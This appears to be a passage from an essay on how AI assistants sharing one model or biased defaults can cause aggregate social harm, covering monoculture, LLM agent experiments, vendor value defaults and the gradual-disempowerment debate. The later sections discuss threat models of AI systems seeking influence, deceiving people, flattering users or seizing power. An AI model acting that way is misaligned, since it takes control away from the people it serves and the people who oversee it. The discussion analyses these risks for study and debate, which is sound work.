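The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). The loss of passenger train service to Ithaca, New York, prompted the paper. Travelers took the plane, the bus or the car in good weather and relied on the train in bad. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway without enough revenue to continue the service, and the town lost the only one that ran in all weather.

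Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes a passage in which Kahn supposes that a hundred consumers each choose a small option and the market responds with a change a hundred times as large. The same people might have voted against that change if asked about it directly. Kahn thought a consumer could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty."

Kahn's travelers made their own choices, so the problem can arise without anyone's values being misread. The railway would still have closed if assistants had perfectly predicted how each resident would travel each day and acted on that. Assistants could also help, though, because they make it easy to ask people whether they want to keep the railway at all. Someone would have to think of asking, but a thousand assistants could then find out in an afternoon what their principals would pay each year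 to keep the trains running.

Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can make society worse off even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one decision-maker acting alone.

Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from a large pool. A human reviewer's first choice turns out well 75% of the time. An algorithm's first choice turns out well 80% of the time and its second choice 60%. If both firms use their own reviewers, who rarely pick the same person, each has a 75% chance of a good hire. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 80%. If both switch, they want the same person, so one has to take the second choice and their average chance falls to 70%. A firm that often ends up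 with the second choice would do better to go back to its reviewers, so the outcome depends partly on whether firms know what their rivals use.

Monoculture also changes who bears the errors. Suppose good applicants each apply to ten firms, and each firm's screening wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the errors are independent, about six in a million are rejected everywhere. If all ten firms use the same model and it gives the same result each time, 30% are rejected everywhere. An audit of any single firm would find the same error rate in both cases.

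The total loss may still be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open how well this holds in other models of monoculture. Even if the total loss is small, the applicants whom every firm turns down can lose a lot.

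### Agents that all avoid the same road

A traffic experiment shows how much worse a shared tendency can make results when people's own errors would have canceled out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running on the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads every day. Each road slowed as more agents took it, so an even split gave the best average trip, 60 minutes.

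The average trip took 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers might see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. An agent that switched roads on its own could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes, but hardly any did, even after 100 days.

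If f is the share of agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before, the average trip in minutes is

60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f]

This applies to a population the same division into squared bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues used for single models. With the warning, the average f was only 0.04, and nearly all the lost time came from bias.

Groups of 20 people who received the same message and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it, but their average rate of following it was 0.51. Of 100 agents playing in groups of the same size, 98 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time. The people's tendencies canceled out across the group, much like the personal misreadings of 10,000 caterers, but the agents shared the same tendency.

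In mixed groups, people learned to take the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. If users bore their agents' delays, people who delegated would be worse off than those who did not. Ezaki and colleagues raise this as a possibility to test, since nobody in the game was traveling on anyone else's behalf.

The agents were wrong about what other drivers would do, not about anyone's values. The size of the effect also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted in the same direction, but the warning added only about 3 minutes to trips with Haiku and 5 minutes to trips with Flash. When the original model could reason before answering, the average trip under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. Agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default setting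 even without the warning, so newer models will not necessarily avoid the problem.

### Whether different models would help

Spreading people across different models could reduce the tilt in the market if the models lean in different directions. If each model leaned by one percentage point in an independent direction, dividing users equally among four of them would typically halve the tilt. If all four leaned the same way, the tilt would remain at one point, so mixing models would not remove the shared preference for Walmart described earlier. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mix models.

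Diversity among assistants also helps keep their biases from shifting a population's overall behavior, but it does little for any one person. Ruth still has one assistant and its bias. If it makes her less sociable and another assistant makes its users more so, the number of dinners in the city may stay the same while she loses her friends.

Agents running on the same model can behave differently if they receive different inputs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each received a different number. The overall split between the options hardly changed, but agents in the same group made the same choice less often.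 Gemini groups also improved, while Haiku agents chose the same option whatever number they received. This remedy reduces clashes between agents' choices, but it wouldn't correct a bias about what people want, because the average choice would stay the same.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list other conditions that affect whether AI produces what they call a monoculture of advice, including how personalized the systems are, how varied the questions are, and how often people act on the answers. Better personalization would help both Ruth and the population, but any remaining shrinkage toward a common default would still make users more alike.

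Giving each person a separate agent creates problems of its own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator.

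The group orders and bookings are closest to Ruth's situation. In each of these scenarios, one user made a request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to a half of cases, that agent committed before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agent honored the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 45% of plain reruns.

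These failures came from poor coordination, and some were easy to fix. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Each team's agents ran on the same model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a mix of models would do better or worse.

A shared agent has advantages, which makes monoculture harder to avoid. One agent that arranged dinners for Ruth's whole circle could prevent two assistants from each waiting for the other to suggest a date. But its idea of how often friends should meet would then apply to all of them, with no other assistant to offer a different one.

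### Values that come with a vendor's model

Organizations delegate routine decisions too, and their members often disagree about what the organization wants. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant answer complaints and choose suppliers. Each decision gives some weight to customers, staff and owners. If nobody has set those weights, the assistant uses whatever weights its training produced, and the company may never see them listed.

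Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how easily a company could move a model away from such defaults. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options: a careful one that matched values AI companies train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy, and one that served a legitimate business aim. In one dilemma, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while it monitors the contamination or stop until it finds the source.

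Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without further context, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favored the careful option without pressure chose the other option more than half the time under pressure. Park also compared an open Llama model before and after the training stage that teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, to isolate that stage's effect.

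| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favored the careful option | Cases in which pressure reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama after this training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

Training therefore had two effects on Llama. It moved the starting point toward the careful option and made that option harder to dislodge. Park expresses the difficulty as the smallest change in the model's behavior that would bring it to an even split. If the model first chooses the careful option with probability p, that change is

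½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

The result is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a 99% default is much harder to reverse than a 90% one. In the trained Llama model, at least one kind of pressure reversed the default in two of the four dilemmas with the smallest thresholds, but no kind reversed it in any of the nine with the largest.

Many companies would be glad that their assistant won't keep selling doubtful food because of a sentence about bankruptcy. Its firmness is a problem only when the company has a good reason to want something else. Park also tested small models with short statements of pressure and did not give them a detailed company policy to follow. The evidence therefore doesn't show that better prompting cannot solve the problem.

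In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups by priority in eight ordinary business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The weights it gave the five groups were about as uneven as before, so the training replaced one set of priorities with another rather than making the model neutral.

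An assistant with the second set of priorities might well buy slightly better flour than the caterer would, because it gives more weight to her customers than she does. It would do the same for other caterers who used the same model. Nobody has measured this in real firms, and Park's rankings come from general descriptions that included nothing about what the particular company wanted. The rankings show which priorities a model might use when a company's instructions don't settle a decision.

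Park recommends that companies test a model on their own dilemmas before giving it authority, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates it. Such tests would catch strong defaults like those in the table, but detecting a tilt of one percentage point in an ordinary choice would take thousands of decisions. Park also suggests, without testing the idea, that companies may prefer to delegate the questions their staff argue about, because the assistant's answer ends the argument. If so, they would hand over the decisions in which the vendor's values matter most and gradually lose practice at settling them.

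### Arguments about gradual drift

Several writers argue that gradual change of this kind could threaten whole societies. Their arguments give value-inference errors very different roles.

Christiano, who thinks a corrigible assistant can repair its small errors, described a slow failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI makes it easier to achieve what people can measure, such as reported satisfaction or fewer recorded crimes, than what they care about, such as good lives or actual safety. As society relies more on such measures, people gradually lose the ability to steer it. Ruth's drift also comes from a persistent gap between what AI pursues and what people want, but her assistant is trying to do what she wants and has misjudged it, whereas the systems in the essay pursue the measure itself. Her case would become more like Christiano's if a developer trained assistants on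 user ratings and users gave high scores to weeks with no awkward messages. The essay also describes a separate failure in which AI systems seek influence, which has little to do with misreading anyone.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh lists social risks from AI that include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. Misread values could add to these risks, for example if assistants gradually left people with fewer friends to rely on in a crisis. But misread values would be a small part of the argument, and adding up individual errors would not show whether a society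 was close to collapse, because that depends on how the disruptions interact.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) come closest to Ruth's case in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that safety work neglects harms that depend on a long history of use and don't appear in any single output. Such harms produce no striking event to report. It is hard to tell whether an assistant made someone lonely or whether she used it more because she was already lonely. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, in whom and for how long.

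There is still little evidence from long-term use. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their interactions with other people. In a four-week chatbot study they also cite, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but that doesn't show that the extra use caused it. Li, Jiang and Liu therefore treat social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate, without assuming that repeated use is harmful. They also warn that following people long enough to detect a harmful pattern could itself invade their privacy.

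In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most far-reaching argument and the one that relies least on misreadings. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money because her work is useful to somebody else.

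If AI can do that work better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. Wages will fall as a share of income, leaving people with less money to influence what companies produce. A government that taxes AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens whose labor it no longer needs. These changes can reinforce one another, because companies can use their growing economic power to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to influence their future, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

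Nearly all of this could happen even if every assistant understood its principal perfectly. Ruth's assistant would spend her money exactly as she wished, but she would have less of it. Assistants could also misread everyone slightly in a society that still needed its people, where restaurants that lost customers would have a reason to find out why. Both problems affect consumer spending, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 70% of US GDP. Purchases are one of the main ways people tell companies what they want. If assistants make those purchases with a shared bias, companies will respond to customers' preferences as the assistants misread them.

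### Whether gradual change leaves time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that this case is much weaker than the case for risk from AIs that seek power. People would lose their wages, but they would still own capital, which AIs could invest for them, and governments could tax AI income. The likelier danger is that a few owners and officials end up with most of the power. The notes also argue that slow harms leave time to respond, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have capable AIs to help them.

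Statistics support this optimism when many users share a bias. By the formula used for the caterer's review, detecting a one-point tilt between two grocery chains takes about 15,500 orders. One household would need about 300 years to place that many, while a million households would need less than three hours. The developer would still need a reference standard, which households could provide by placing one randomly chosen order in a thousand themselves, as the caterer could with one in ten. The developer would then have enough comparisons in less than four months.

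So the biases that matter most to a population are also the easiest to detect, at least for a company that holds the records. This doesn't help Ruth much if the error is specific to her. Detection also works less well if the assistants have already changed what people want, because the orders people place themselves will reflect the change. More time helps only if someone takes measurements, and nobody counted Ruth's dinners during her two years.

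The notes also give a reason to doubt that mild misalignment can last. Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks if AIs stay slightly misaligned for many years, but not enough to seek power. During those years, however, people will set millions of very capable AIs to work on alignment. If these AIs are aligned well enough to make progress, each generation should improve the alignment of the next. Otherwise, the danger is more likely to resemble the familiar one of AIs that deceive people or seize power.

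This argument has some force for errors with a technical cause, such as shrinkage toward a default or a preference for certain retailers, because better methods could remove much of both. It has less force where the right answer is in dispute, because research would not settle whether the assistant should serve Ruth as she was or as she has become. The notes themselves describe how mild misalignment might persist: people prefer AIs that flatter them, companies sell what people prefer, and few want to hear what they are losing. Their author found this more convincing than expected, but still thought it unlikely on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

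Much of the dispute that followed was about what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied in the comments that the argument doesn't depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. It would depend on misalignment only under a far more demanding definition, such as carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. The notes' author disagreed, thinking that even AIs that met only the modest definition would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than power-seeking.

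Ruth's assistant would pass the modest test but fail one that required it to get her values right. The claim that gradual harm requires misalignment could therefore be correct under the strict definition and wrong under the looser one, even for the same assistant.

Kulveit also doubted that people who keep formal power will keep real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has little say in how much or what for. Another commenter objected that British kings noticed they were losing power. One was executed and another deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered this. People may likewise notice a serious loss of power long before it is complete.

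Noticing a problem may not be enough if correcting it is expensive. Another critic expected competition to keep people using less aligned systems even after researchers had found better ones, because the better ones would cost more or do less. A small shared bias could persist for the same reason. A developer might know that its assistants favor one grocery chain by one percentage point and leave the bias in place, because no customer has complained and a rival's assistant is faster.
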